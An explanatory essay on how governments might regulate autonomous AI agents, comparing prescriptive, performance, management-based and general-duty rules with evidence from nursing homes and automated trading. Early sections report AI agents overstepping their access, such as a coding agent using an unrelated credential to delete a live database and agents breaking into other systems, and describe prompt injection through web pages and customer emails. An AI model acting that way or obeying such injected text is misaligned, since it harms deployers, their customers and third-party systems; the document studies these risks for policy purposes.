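# Prescriptive Rules or Outcome-Based Principles for Governing Autonomous AI Agents

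## AI agents and the four kinds of rule that could govern them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, program code or a payment account, with little human direction. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, buy goods and move money. Governments are now deciding what to require of firms that make agents and firms that use them. Much of the debate is about whether the law should tell a firm exactly what to do or set the result and leave the method to the firm. Regulators of banks, food factories and chemical plants have worked on that question for decades. Most of the evidence comes from their experience, since rules for agents are too new to have much of a record.

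### Agents and the companies behind them

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products that met four criteria. A product had to do most of a task on its own, though it could still turn to a person for critical decisions. It had to break a broad objective into steps, which in practice meant using a tool at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It had to have permission to write to a computer system as well as read from it. It also had to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Under this definition, a program that refunds every order returned within 30 days is not an agent, because it does one fixed thing. A chatbot that drafts replies for a clerk to send is not an agent either, because the clerk decides whether to act on them.

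Suppose an online retailer runs an agent that reads customers' email, works out whether a refund is due, pays it if so, and orders new stock with a company card. The retailer rents the agent's language model from an AI company, but it wrote the agent's instructions itself and connected the model to its mailbox, order records and card.

The AI company is the developer. It trained the model and may replace it with a newer version several times a year, which changes the agent's behavior even when the retailer has changed nothing. The retailer is the deployer, the organization that puts the agent to work and chooses its tools and limits. The users are the people who give the agent tasks, here the employee who tells it to stock up before a holiday and the customer who writes in about a broken kettle.

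Often there is another firm between the developer and the deployer. Thirteen of the 30 products in the index are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The platform and the business each contribute to the finished agent, and Staufer and colleagues write that "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution". Nearly all the products run on one of three model families, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a flaw in one family can affect many agents at once.

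### Why acting through tools changes the risk

A chatbot's mistakes usually reach the world through a person. If a chatbot wrongly advises a clerk that a customer is due $900, the clerk can look at the order before paying, whereas the retailer's agent makes the payment itself. The agent may repeat the mistake on every similar email that arrives overnight, and some of its actions, such as a confirmed order for 4,000 frying pans, are hard to undo. Stopping it may also be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to halt four of the 30 products while they were running.

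Even reading text can be risky for an AI agent that can spend money. Language models do not reliably separate the material they are reading from the instructions they are supposed to follow. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in ordinary text, a technique known as prompt injection. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious web page could pass commands to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. A dishonest customer could try the same on the retailer by writing in an email that the refund policy changed this morning. The trick would make a chatbot give a wrong answer, but it may make an agent with a payment tool send the customer money.

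The harm an agent can do also depends on what it has access to, which may be much more than its task needs. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at a small software company. A coding agent ran into a login problem, found a credential for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database.

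Larger incidents followed, and regulators began to investigate. During the summer, agents developed by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models. In September, Townsend (2026) reported in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency was investigating a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Late that month, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed an investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the investigation is the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents.

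Two regulators have given much the same answer about who is responsible for an agent. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority holds a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent, and includes refund handling among its worked examples. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, compares an agent to a tool: when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Other parts of the law fit agents less well. The article also reports US Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, who pointed out that the main American hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. A company whose agent accessed someone else's system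 may not have intended it to do so.

Even when it is clear who is responsible, rules can differ widely in what they require that party, here the retailer, to do before anything goes wrong.

### Means or ends, one cause or the whole problem

The most useful way to sort those commands comes from outside AI. A US pipeline regulator asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government on technical questions, how safety regulators should choose between regulatory designs, especially for rare, catastrophic accidents. The resulting scheme, set out in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), is based on two distinctions.

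The first distinction is between means and ends. A means-based rule requires a firm to take or avoid an action, such as fitting a certain valve, keeping certain documents, or inspecting equipment at set intervals. An ends-based rule requires the firm to reach or avoid a result but lets it choose how. For example, a building code might require that everyone inside can get out within a set number of minutes, without mentioning staircases.

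The second distinction is how much of the problem a rule addresses. A micro-level rule addresses one contributor to the harm. American vehicle safety law consists of hundreds of these, with largely separate standards for lighting, braking, stability and occupant protection, each meant to reduce road deaths. A macro-level rule directs the firm to address the whole problem. The agency that writes the vehicle safety standards also regulates fuel economy, by setting an average that a carmaker's whole fleet must reach and letting the carmaker decide on weight, engine size and aerodynamics.

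Together, the two distinctions produce four kinds of rule. For each kind, the table lists an industrial example from the National Academies and a command that a government could give the retailer.

| | Means: the firm must take an action | Ends: the firm must reach a result |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: one cause of harm | **Prescriptive rule.** Industry: install a particular type of valve. Retailer: have an employee approve every refund above $500 before the agent pays it. | **Performance standard.** Industry: limit sulfur dioxide emissions to a certain level. Retailer: get no more than 1 in 100 refund decisions wrong in any quarter. |
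| Macro: the whole problem | **Management-based rule.** Industry: set up a safety management program, and revise the plan at regular intervals. Retailer: analyze how the agent could cause harm, control the hazards, and redo the analysis whenever the model changes. | **General duty.** Industry: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards. Retailer: do not cause customers foreseeable loss. |

An inspector can check the $500 rule by sorting the payment log by amount and looking for an employee's approval beside each refund over $500. The rule addresses only one source of loss, large mistaken payments. Ten thousand mistaken refunds of $40 each would cost the retailer $400,000 without requiring any approval.

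The limit on wrong refunds would catch those. But somebody first has to define "wrong", perhaps as any decision that departs from the customer's legal rights or the retailer's own terms, and somebody has to recheck a sample of decisions against that definition. The retailer can choose how to meet the limit, for example by adding human approval, having a second model check decisions, or no longer giving the agent difficult cases. The standard covers only refunds, so an agent that met it comfortably could still leak customers' addresses or spend all the money on the company card.

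A hazard analysis has to cover all of this. The retailer would list what could go wrong (an email with hidden commands, a forged supplier invoice, a card with too high a limit), choose a control for each item, write the plan down, carry it out, check whether it works and revise it. One control might be human approval above $500, but it could also be approval above $50 or a cap on total refunds per day. The inspector reads the plan and the records and has to judge whether their reasoning is sound.

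The general duty comes with no list or plan to inspect. The retailer finds out whether it has complied after a customer has suffered or faced a loss, when a regulator or court asks what the retailer should have foreseen. Such duties still shape conduct in advance. The National Academies give the example of wet-floor signs, which the threat of liability can lead cleaners to put out without any rule requiring them. Something similar may be starting with agents. Ferguson has rejected detailed European-style compliance rules but insists that audit trails show what really happened, and Zweifel-Keegan concludes that firms will in effect need tamper-proof logs of who authorized each task and what permissions the agent had.

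A government can use more than one of the four kinds of rule. The rules for an industry can include hundreds of commands of different kinds, and the retailer could face all four commands in the table on the same day. A single rule can also combine kinds. A requirement to wear protective equipment that has passed a fire test combines an action with a result, as would a requirement that the retailer use only models that have passed a test of resistance to hidden commands.

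Taxes and disclosure rules also fit within the four cells. A tax on emissions is a performance standard that charges for each unit emitted instead of penalizing only emissions above a limit, and a fee for every wrong refund would work the same way. Disclosure rules belong in different cells depending on their purpose. If the retailer must label its agent as an AI so that customers know what they are dealing with, the rule is prescriptive because it requires a specific action aimed at one cause of harm. If the retailer must compile and report the agent's failures so that its own managers confront them, the rule is an elementary form of management-based regulation.

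How exactly a rule is worded is a separate matter, since any of the four can be drafted loosely or tightly.

### Why "prescriptive or outcome-based" is a misleading pair

Public argument about regulation usually uses two categories instead of four, and those two differ on both distinctions. When the National Academies matched common labels to the cells, "prescriptive" meant rules that require actions on a single cause, and "outcome-based" meant rules that require results on the whole problem. Those cells are at opposite corners of the table, so a government that moves from one to the other stops requiring particular actions and also stops dealing with causes one by one. If safety then improves or worsens, the labels do not show which change was responsible.

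Many people use "outcome-based" more widely, for any rule stated as a result. That use is more sensible because it includes performance standards as well as general duties. It still doesn't cover management-based rules, which are prescriptive in the ordinary sense. They require a firm to analyse its hazards, write a plan and review it, and the firm may not substitute something else. As the National Academies put it, "they literally tell firms how to manage themselves". A retailer that did the analysis conscientiously and followed its plan may have complied despite a terrible year, while a spotless refund record doesn't excuse skipping the analysis. Yet the rule lets the retailer choose its own controls, which is usually the freedom people want when they ask for outcome-based regulation.

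So people tend to use the label "performance-based" inconsistently. It appears in two cells of the committee's list, once for rules that set a measured result and once for management-based rules, which set none. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, call the second usage a mislabeling in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. They point out that a management-based rule does not require a firm to show any reduction in the risk of major incidents, and that a firm would struggle to show one because such incidents are so rare and complex.

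The confusion matters for agents because "prescriptive" sounds rigid and "performance-based" sounds modern. A minister who promises performance-based regulation of AI agents might mean a tested limit on harmful errors, or a duty to keep a risk management file, which sets no such limit. Evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does, so anyone judging whether the policy will work has to ask which one the minister means.

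### The usual claims for each kind

Each kind of rule has a standard set of claimed advantages and drawbacks. The National Academies present these as claims to be tested against circumstances. Coglianese and Menzies are more critical, faulting regulators for relying on simplistic lists of generic pros and cons. The claims are still the right place to start, since they help identify what to look for in the record.

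The main argument for prescriptive rules is their clarity, since the firm knows what to do and the inspector can see whether it has done it. Their drawbacks are that they address the harm that worried the government only indirectly, and that they are rigid. If someone invents a better safeguard than human approval, the retailer must go on paying people to approve refunds until the government grants a waiver or repeals the rule. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) identifies two further drawbacks. A uniform requirement will demand too much of some firms and too little of others, and a firm that must install a named technology has less reason to look for a better one.

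Performance standards target the harm more directly and let firms compete to find the cheapest way of meeting them. But they depend on monitoring and testing, which can be expensive or too unreliable to prove a breach. Coglianese and Lazer note that a uniform standard can also fit badly because the cost of meeting it varies between firms. A retailer with three product lines will find a 1 percent error limit much easier to meet than one with 40,000 products and a dozen returns policies. A charge per error eases this problem by giving firms that can improve cheaply a reason to do better than average.

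The main argument for management-based rules is that they leave decisions to the people who know most about the operation. A regulator can also write one such rule more easily than a hundred detailed ones, and can use it where results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers overlook some precautions that would pay for themselves, because looking for them costs more than the firm expects to gain. A required analysis makes the firm look, and it may then adopt improvements it finds. Coglianese and Lazer also expect employees and managers to comply more readily with rules that their own organization wrote.

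However, the regulator needs staff who can judge whether each firm's plan is serious or poor, and many agencies lack such people. Small firms may lack them too. The retailer might have to hire a specialist or retrain its staff to produce a useful hazard analysis.

General duties target the harm directly, but they rely on fear of a penalty, which may be too weak to deter a firm. The firm may believe it will never have an accident. Insurance or bankruptcy may limit its losses, and sometimes the profit from misconduct exceeds the penalty. The National Academies observe that penalties after the event may be unacceptable as the only control on catastrophes. This concern does not apply to the retailer's refunds, but it might apply to an agent able to break into other companies' computers.

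### When to choose the management-based kind

Coglianese and Lazer ask when a government should prefer one kind of rule to another. They largely leave aside general duties and compare the other three kinds by the stage of a firm's work at which each applies. Management-based rules apply while the firm is planning, and prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, apply when it acts. Performance standards apply at the end, to the firm's output, by which they mean the benefit or harm its activity brings to the rest of society.

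They begin by imagining a government that can research, monitor and enforce at no cost. The choice of rule would not matter to that government, because it could write an infinitely detailed technical code and amend it as fast as technology moved, put an exact price on every harm, or read every firm's plan and see at once whether it was sound. Real governments have limited money and staff, so the sensible choice is the rule that reaches the goal at the lowest combined cost to the government and the firms. Which rule that is depends largely on what the government can find out cheaply.

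Which kind of rule works best depends mostly on two conditions. The first is how much it costs to measure the results, or something that tracks them closely. For example, a regulator can estimate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the plant, without a detector on the chimney. The second is how similar the regulated firms are, both in whether their operations resemble each other at any one time and in whether their technology stays the same over the years.

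A performance standard is workable where results are easy to measure. A prescriptive rule is workable where firms are alike and their technology is stable, because the government can find one good method and require it of every firm. Neither works well in a varied or fast-changing industry whose results are hard to measure, because no single method suits every firm and the government cannot easily check whether firms meet a target. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules in such industries, other things being equal.

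They caution that the benefits are only potential until the regulator gets firms to take public goals seriously in their plans and then follow the plans. Some of these laws don't try to do both. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less and to have a state-authorized planner certify each plan, but it does not require firms to follow their plans.

Deployers of AI agents clearly meet the condition about variety. A retailer's refund agent has little in common with one that schedules hospital staff, and either can change suddenly when the developer releases a new model. Developers fit the condition less well. Staufer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could concentrate on a handful of systems, because three families of model underlie nearly every major product. A rule that is too uniform for thousands of deployers might suit a few developers reasonably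 well, at least until their technology changes.

Whether the condition about measurement is met depends on the harm, even within the one retailer. Wrong refunds are frequent, and an inspector could get a fair estimate of the error rate by rechecking a few hundred decisions a month, so by Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning a performance standard would be enough. A hijacked agent might hand over the customer database once in ten years or never, so a year without an incident is little evidence of how likely one is. The argument for a required analysis is much stronger for that hazard. It makes more sense to match rules to particular harms than to pick one kind of rule for all AI agents.

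Coglianese and Lazer assume that a firm can find out how to prevent harm more easily than the government can, but with agents that knowledge is split between the retailer and the developer. The retailer knows its customers, its suppliers and the limit on its card, but it cannot inspect the model's inner workings. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but it cannot foresee every use that a deployer will make of it. Published information does not fill the gap, since Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. A hazard analysis required of the retailer alone would rest partly on guesses about the model, so a management-based rule for agents would also have to make developers give deployers the test results and known failures that the analysis needs.

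## How precise a rule should be

A government can word any of the four kinds of rule precisely or broadly, as these commands to the retailer with the refund agent show.

| Kind of rule | Exact wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | Have an employee approve every refund above $500. | Have a suitable person approve unusually large refunds. |
| Performance standard | Get no more than 1 in 100 refund decisions wrong in any quarter. | Keep refund errors to a reasonable level. |
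| Management-based rule | Redo the hazard analysis on the official form within 30 days of any change of model. | Keep the agent's risks under appropriate review. |
| General duty | Repay within 14 days any money a customer loses through the agent's mistake. | Do not cause customers foreseeable loss. |

Legal writers usually call the broad version a "standard", but "principle" is less confusing because a performance standard can be as exact as a speed limit. A principle gets an exact meaning only when someone applies it, perhaps the retailer's lawyer before the agent goes live or a judge three years later.

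Most bodies of law contain both rules and principles. Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, criticizes the habit of labeling a whole regulatory system "rules-based" or "principles-based". It is more useful to ask of each requirement whether the benefits of exactness outweigh its drawbacks.

### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

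The best-known analysis of this trade-off comes from the economics of law. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes exact rules from principles by whether the law's content is settled before people act or only afterward. To set the $500 limit, a government has to collect refund data, hear from retailers and consumer groups, and agree on a number. If it writes "unusually large" instead, it can skip most of that work, but every retailer, inspector and judge who applies the phrase has to do some of it. An exact rule therefore takes more work to write than a principle, but less work each time someone applies it.

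The total cost of either is the drafting cost plus the number of applications times the cost of each. The two totals are equal when

number of applications = (extra cost of drafting the exact rule) ÷ (extra cost of applying the principle once)

In an invented example, the exact rule costs $5 million to draft and $2,000 per application, while the principle costs $0.5 million to draft and $12,000 per application. The exact rule therefore costs $4.5 million more to draft but saves $10,000 per application, so the two break even at 450 applications, when each has cost $5.9 million in total. The principle is cheaper for 100 applications, at $1.7 million against $5.2 million, but the exact rule is cheaper for 2,000, at $9 million against $24.5 million.

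An application is any occasion on which somebody has to work out what the law requires, and most applications never involve a court. A retailer that pays for legal advice before switching on its agent has applied the law once. Exact rules can improve behavior as well as save money. Kaplow points out that learning what an existing rule says costs less than predicting what a court will later decide, so more people are likely to find out what the law requires before they act.

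The sooner an exact rule goes out of date, the more often it must be applied each year to justify its cost. A rule that lasts five years needs 90 applications a year to reach 450, while one that lasts six months needs 900 a year. The second figure is slightly too low if the principle would have lasted the whole five years. The government would then write ten exact rules for $50 million instead of one principle for $0.5 million, and would need 990 applications a year to justify the extra cost. This figure depends heavily on the cost of revision. If each revision costs $1 million instead of $5 million, it falls to 270 a year.

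AI agents act very often, which favors exact rules. The retailer's programmer can write the $500 limit into the payment software once, and checking each refund then costs almost nothing. If the limit is only "unusually large", the retailer has to send doubtful refunds to a person or pick a number itself, at the risk that a court would have picked a different one. Thousands of other deployers face the same problem. But developers keep replacing their models, which favors principles, because a rule written around one model's weaknesses may be useless for the next.

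Which effect is larger depends on what the rule is about. A limit on payments could last for years, because a mistaken $900 refund costs the retailer the same amount when the agent runs on a new model. A list of suspicious phrases that an agent's email filter must block might be out of date within weeks, because attackers would stop using those phrases. A government can reasonably set an exact payment limit and write a broader rule for the filter.

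### Clear, easy to apply, and fitted to its purpose

The break-even formula leaves out the harm from wrong results. An exact rule can include many exceptions, so it doesn't necessarily fit individual cases worse than a principle does, though people often assume it will. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when lawmakers or courts supply the detail. For example, a government could publish refund limits for 60 product categories in advance, while a court interpreting "unusually large" could settle on a single crude figure.

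The law professor Colin Diver offers a fuller set of tests in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983). A rule should be transparent, meaning that its words have definite meanings everyone concerned accepts; accessible, meaning that it is easy to apply to a real situation; and congruent, meaning that it produces the results its makers wanted. Diver uses the example of when airline pilots should retire to show how these qualities conflict.

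Suppose the aim is to retire a pilot once the risk of accidents outweighs the cost of training a replacement. A rule that nobody may fly after turning 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may leave unsafe pilots of 55 in the air. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems closer to the aim, but people will disagree about whom it covers. A set of tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and a dozen other measurements might be both clear and accurate, but it would be very hard to use.

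Adding an exception to the rule doesn't remove the conflict. If the government exempts fit pilots over 60, it has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a test that requires lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying a plane.

Diver therefore expects the right degree of precision to vary from rule to rule. Clarity matters most where violations are easy to hide, as with overfishing or the unsafe transport of chemicals, and where officials must settle many disputes. Flexible or very detailed wording is better where a wrong classification does great damage. Licensing decisions also tend to rest on broad criteria, since the official must predict the effects of a whole operation. By this reasoning, a ban on deleting an agent's payment records should be exact, because deletion is easy to conceal. Deciding whether to permit the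 release of an agent that can break into computers would involve a broader judgment.

Another, less respectable reason for vagueness is that it lets rule-makers put off an argument. Members of a legislature or commission who disagree about a policy can agree on "unreasonable risk" much sooner than on a specific age limit. Somebody else has to settle the disagreement later, often with fewer people taking part.

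Reading a rule is a poor way to judge how clear it is. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the two wordings would be equally clear. Diver suggests asking a sample of the people governed by a rule to apply it to hypothetical cases. The rule's clarity would be measured by how much they agreed with one another, its fit by how much they agreed with the drafters, and its ease of application by how long they took. Few regulators have tried anything like this, but one well-known comparison comes from nursing homes.

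### Thirty-one broad standards against several hundred detailed ones

In 1987, after a series of scandals, the Australian government introduced 31 very broad standards for nursing homes. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a homelike environment. American inspectors, by contrast, had more than 500 federal requirements to check by 1986, and most checked over a thousand once state requirements were included. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) report in *The Politics of Legalism* that they began their research expecting inspectors to apply the Australian standards inconsistently, and were rather embarrassed by the standards when talking to American officials.

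The researchers tested the Australian standards in a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, only one of which refused to take part. A government team of two or three inspectors visited each home as usual. An experienced nurse working for the researchers inspected it at the same time, without discussing the standards with the team. The team and the nurse each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", and then compared results. On the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88 percent of homes before conferring and 94 percent afterward. For a home's total score across all 31 standards, the reliability coefficient (where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.93 before conferring and 0.96 afterward.

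Fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed about failures as often as about passes, so the high agreement was not simply a result of nearly every home passing everything.

Inspectors seem to have agreed far less in the American studies that Braithwaite and Braithwaite collected. When state and federal inspectors visited the same 20 Wisconsin homes about a month apart, they cited 437 deficiencies between them and agreed on 8 percent. In Tennessee, a second team inspected 21 homes a day after the first team had left. It found twice as many deficiencies overall but cited only a quarter of the regulations that the first team had cited. Agreement was highest in 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where both teams cited 58 percent of the deficiencies.

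The gap between the countries is probably real but smaller than it appears from these figures. The American percentages count only the failures that inspectors cited, while the Australian ones also count shared passes. If the Wisconsin inspectors rated 20 homes on about 500 requirements each, they made some 10,000 ratings and disagreed on about 400, or 96 percent agreement if shared passes count. The timing also differed, because both sides were in the Australian homes together, as they were in New York and Massachusetts, where the Americans agreed most. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the studies were small and flawed and that their hypothesis may be wrong. They also suspect that inspectors from different Australian states would have agreed less.

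Still, they watched 103 inspections in the two countries, and their observations give a plausible reason for the gap. No American team could check hundreds of requirements in one visit. Inspectors forgot some requirements and used others out of habit. They would notice a problem, search the list for a requirement to cite it under, and mark the rest as met without checking. Two teams could see the same problem and cite different requirements. One team thought a home's food problems were serious enough to need a specialist, so it passed the home on every dietary requirement. The specialist came two weeks later and failed the home on many of them.

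The drafters had added detail to limit inspectors' discretion, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite argue that the detail increased it, because an inspector with several possible citations could choose a harsh or a lenient one. The Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards one by one. They had to explain each rating to the home's managers, so they went back for evidence on any standard where they had none. When a word such as "privacy" was unclear, they asked what it meant to the resident concerned. The managers had also learned how inspectors understood the standards, since 93 percent of the directors of nursing had attended a course on them.

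Evidence from within the United States supports part of this explanation. Researchers in Wisconsin had pairs of nursing-home professionals rate nine homes on only 11 criteria, and the ratings had a reliability of 0.78. The ratings had almost no relation to the number of violations that government inspectors found using the full list of regulations.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of broad wording. The Australian standards were broad, but they were also few, and most concerned results for residents. The American requirements were numerous, and many concerned procedures and equipment. Many were also vague, so the study is better evidence against long lists than against exact rules. It gives little reason to think that inspectors would apply a single $500 limit inconsistently.

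### When principles might be more certain than rules

John Braithwaite later extended the argument beyond nursing homes. *Rules and Principles* (2002) argues that principles give more certainty than rules where conduct is complex and changing, contrary to the usual view that a government gives up certainty for flexibility when it chooses a principle.

The earlier nursing-home study describes an inspection in Chicago that illustrates the reasoning. A regulation barred a man and a woman in adjoining rooms from sharing a toilet. The inspector found a home breaking this rule, but neither resident could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them. He ignored the violation but warned the managers that another inspector might not. The regulation was clear, yet the home could not predict how officials would apply it. Braithwaite and Braithwaite think inspectors would have agreed easily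 if they had been told to look only at what was best for the residents.

Such conflicts arise when a case comes up that a rule's drafters did not foresee, so they should be rare where conduct is simple and stable and common where it isn't. Suppose the retailer's agent pays a $900 refund as two payments of $450, or a newer model starts offering $900 in store credit. Inspectors might disagree about whether the $500 rule applies, but they would probably agree that a person should have approved the transaction if the requirement covered "unusually large" payments instead. For an ordinary $900 refund, the exact rule is still more certain.

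This challenges the break-even calculation's assumption that exact rules are cheap to apply. If exceptions and amendments raised the cost of applying the exact rule in the invented example from $2,000 to $12,000, the rule would never recover its extra drafting cost. Diver also warns that more exactness can eventually reduce compliance, because people have to find the right provision among many.

Principles also take time and money to establish, because people have to develop a shared understanding of what they mean. The Australian government negotiated its nursing-home standards with the industry, unions and consumer groups, and nearly every home sent its director to be trained. A regulator that told deployers tomorrow to keep their agents under "appropriate" control would be doing so without any such negotiation or training. Two inspectors might interpret the word quite differently until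 the regulator published worked examples and decisions.

### What the Australian inspectors missed

Inspectors can all agree and still be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite write that Australian inspectors reliably found problems that "shallow digging" could expose, but reliably missed deeper ones. To check whether residents controlled their own money, for instance, a team asked the manager to explain the system, looked at the paperwork and talked to residents. It did not audit the accounts, so it could miss fraud. American inspectors had to check systematically for mistakes in giving out medicines, and often found error rates of 10 percent or more. The Australians had no such procedure and missed such errors.

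Australian aged care later failed badly. The Aged Care Act of 1997 moved nursing homes to a new accreditation system with 44 expected outcomes, which were still broadly worded. In 2017 South Australia's government decided to close Oakden, a state-run home for older people with dementia and mental illness, after the state's chief psychiatrist documented abuse and neglect there. Oakden had passed its accreditation the year before. The Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, a national public inquiry, estimated in 2021 that at least one in three people in aged care had received substandard care.

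These failures are little evidence of whether inspectors in the early 1990s agreed with one another, which is what the study measured, and they happened under a different inspection system. They also do not show that detailed rules would have protected residents better. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes terrible care in American homes as well. Inspectors thought one of those homes should probably close, but they took only weak action because the lawyer for another home had recently given them a very hard time.

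But the failures count against treating consistent inspection as proof of good care. Even during the fieldwork for the 2007 book, when Australian ratings were highly consistent, the researchers learned of an Australian home where two nursing aides had punctured a resident's bowel by using a garden hose for an enema.

The same weakness could affect the supervision of AI agents. Suppose a broad legal rule requires the retailer's agent to be secure against hidden commands. Two inspectors might read the security policy, interview the same manager and agree that the agent passes, without sending it a hostile email. An exact testing procedure would be more likely to expose a vulnerability, even if the legal rule stayed broad. Braithwaite and Braithwaite recommended a similar mixture for nursing homes. They wanted Australia to keep its few broad standards but borrow some American procedures, such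 as systematically watching nurses treat residents.

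## Prescriptive rules, tested in automated trading

Software that trades on stock and futures exchanges can place thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake. Regulators in the United States and Europe require firms that use this software to install specific safeguards. That makes automated trading the closest regulated precedent for AI agents that spend money, although most trading programs follow fixed instructions and perform one narrow kind of action.

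### The required controls

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after a "flash crash" in which many share prices collapsed and quickly recovered. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. The European Commission's more detailed counterpart, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm.

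Under the European rules, a firm must test a trading program away from the live market before using it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorize its release. The firm must also set limits in advance on what the program may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it may build up. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can withstand twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months.

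Under the American rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker's controls must also check each order before it reaches the exchange. They must reject orders that are too large, too far from a sensible price, or apparently duplicates, as well as orders that would take a customer over its credit limit or the broker over its own capital limit. A $1 million order might pass the size check but fail the credit check because the customer has already used up its credit. With few exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen its own limits.

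The EU adds a cap on the number of messages a firm may send to an exchange. It also requires a throttle: after a trading strategy has run a preset number of times, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff must watch the program trade in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, which the standard calls "kill functionality".

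Most of these requirements are prescriptive, since each specifies a particular device or action aimed at one cause of loss. But few set exact figures. The five-second alert and the doubled test volume do, but both the SEC and the EU leave the firm to decide how large an order is too large.

Both sets of rules also contain management-based clauses. An American broker must document a system of controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access and review it at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify compliance. A European firm needs a procedure for approving and updating algorithms and a review before any material change. It must also assess itself every year and fix any deficiencies.

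### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, about a year after the Market Access Rule took effect, faulty software at Knight made unwanted trades that lost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

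Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which after that would send orders indefinitely if activated.

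In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the on-off signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled their orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

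Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so those servers started running Power Peg too. When the trading stopped after 45 minutes, Knight had about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion, which it would have to buy back.

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, and at that rate a working block at $2 million would have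 taken effect in about a second. Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that showed positions but not limits, and that lagged when trading was heavy.

The management-based clauses had not exposed these gaps. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

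### Whether a more exact rule would have helped

Knight's loss is poor evidence that prescriptive rules fail, because the firm lacked two controls that the SEC said the rule already required: a check on orders just before they went to the market, and an automatic block tied to the firm's total exposure. It is harder to say whether tighter wording would have made Knight adopt those controls or prevented the installation error.

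In its order, the SEC suggested that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the accident. A rule requiring one would have been easy to follow. But the SEC also named two other procedures that might have worked, retesting the old code in 2005 and routing the error emails into the firm's monitoring. The drafters in 2010 would have had to think of at least one of these, and of the equivalent for every other firm's software. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only the exact cause of earlier accidents, such as one in 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. A regulator that wrote a new rule after each accident would also be addressing only the exact causes of past accidents.

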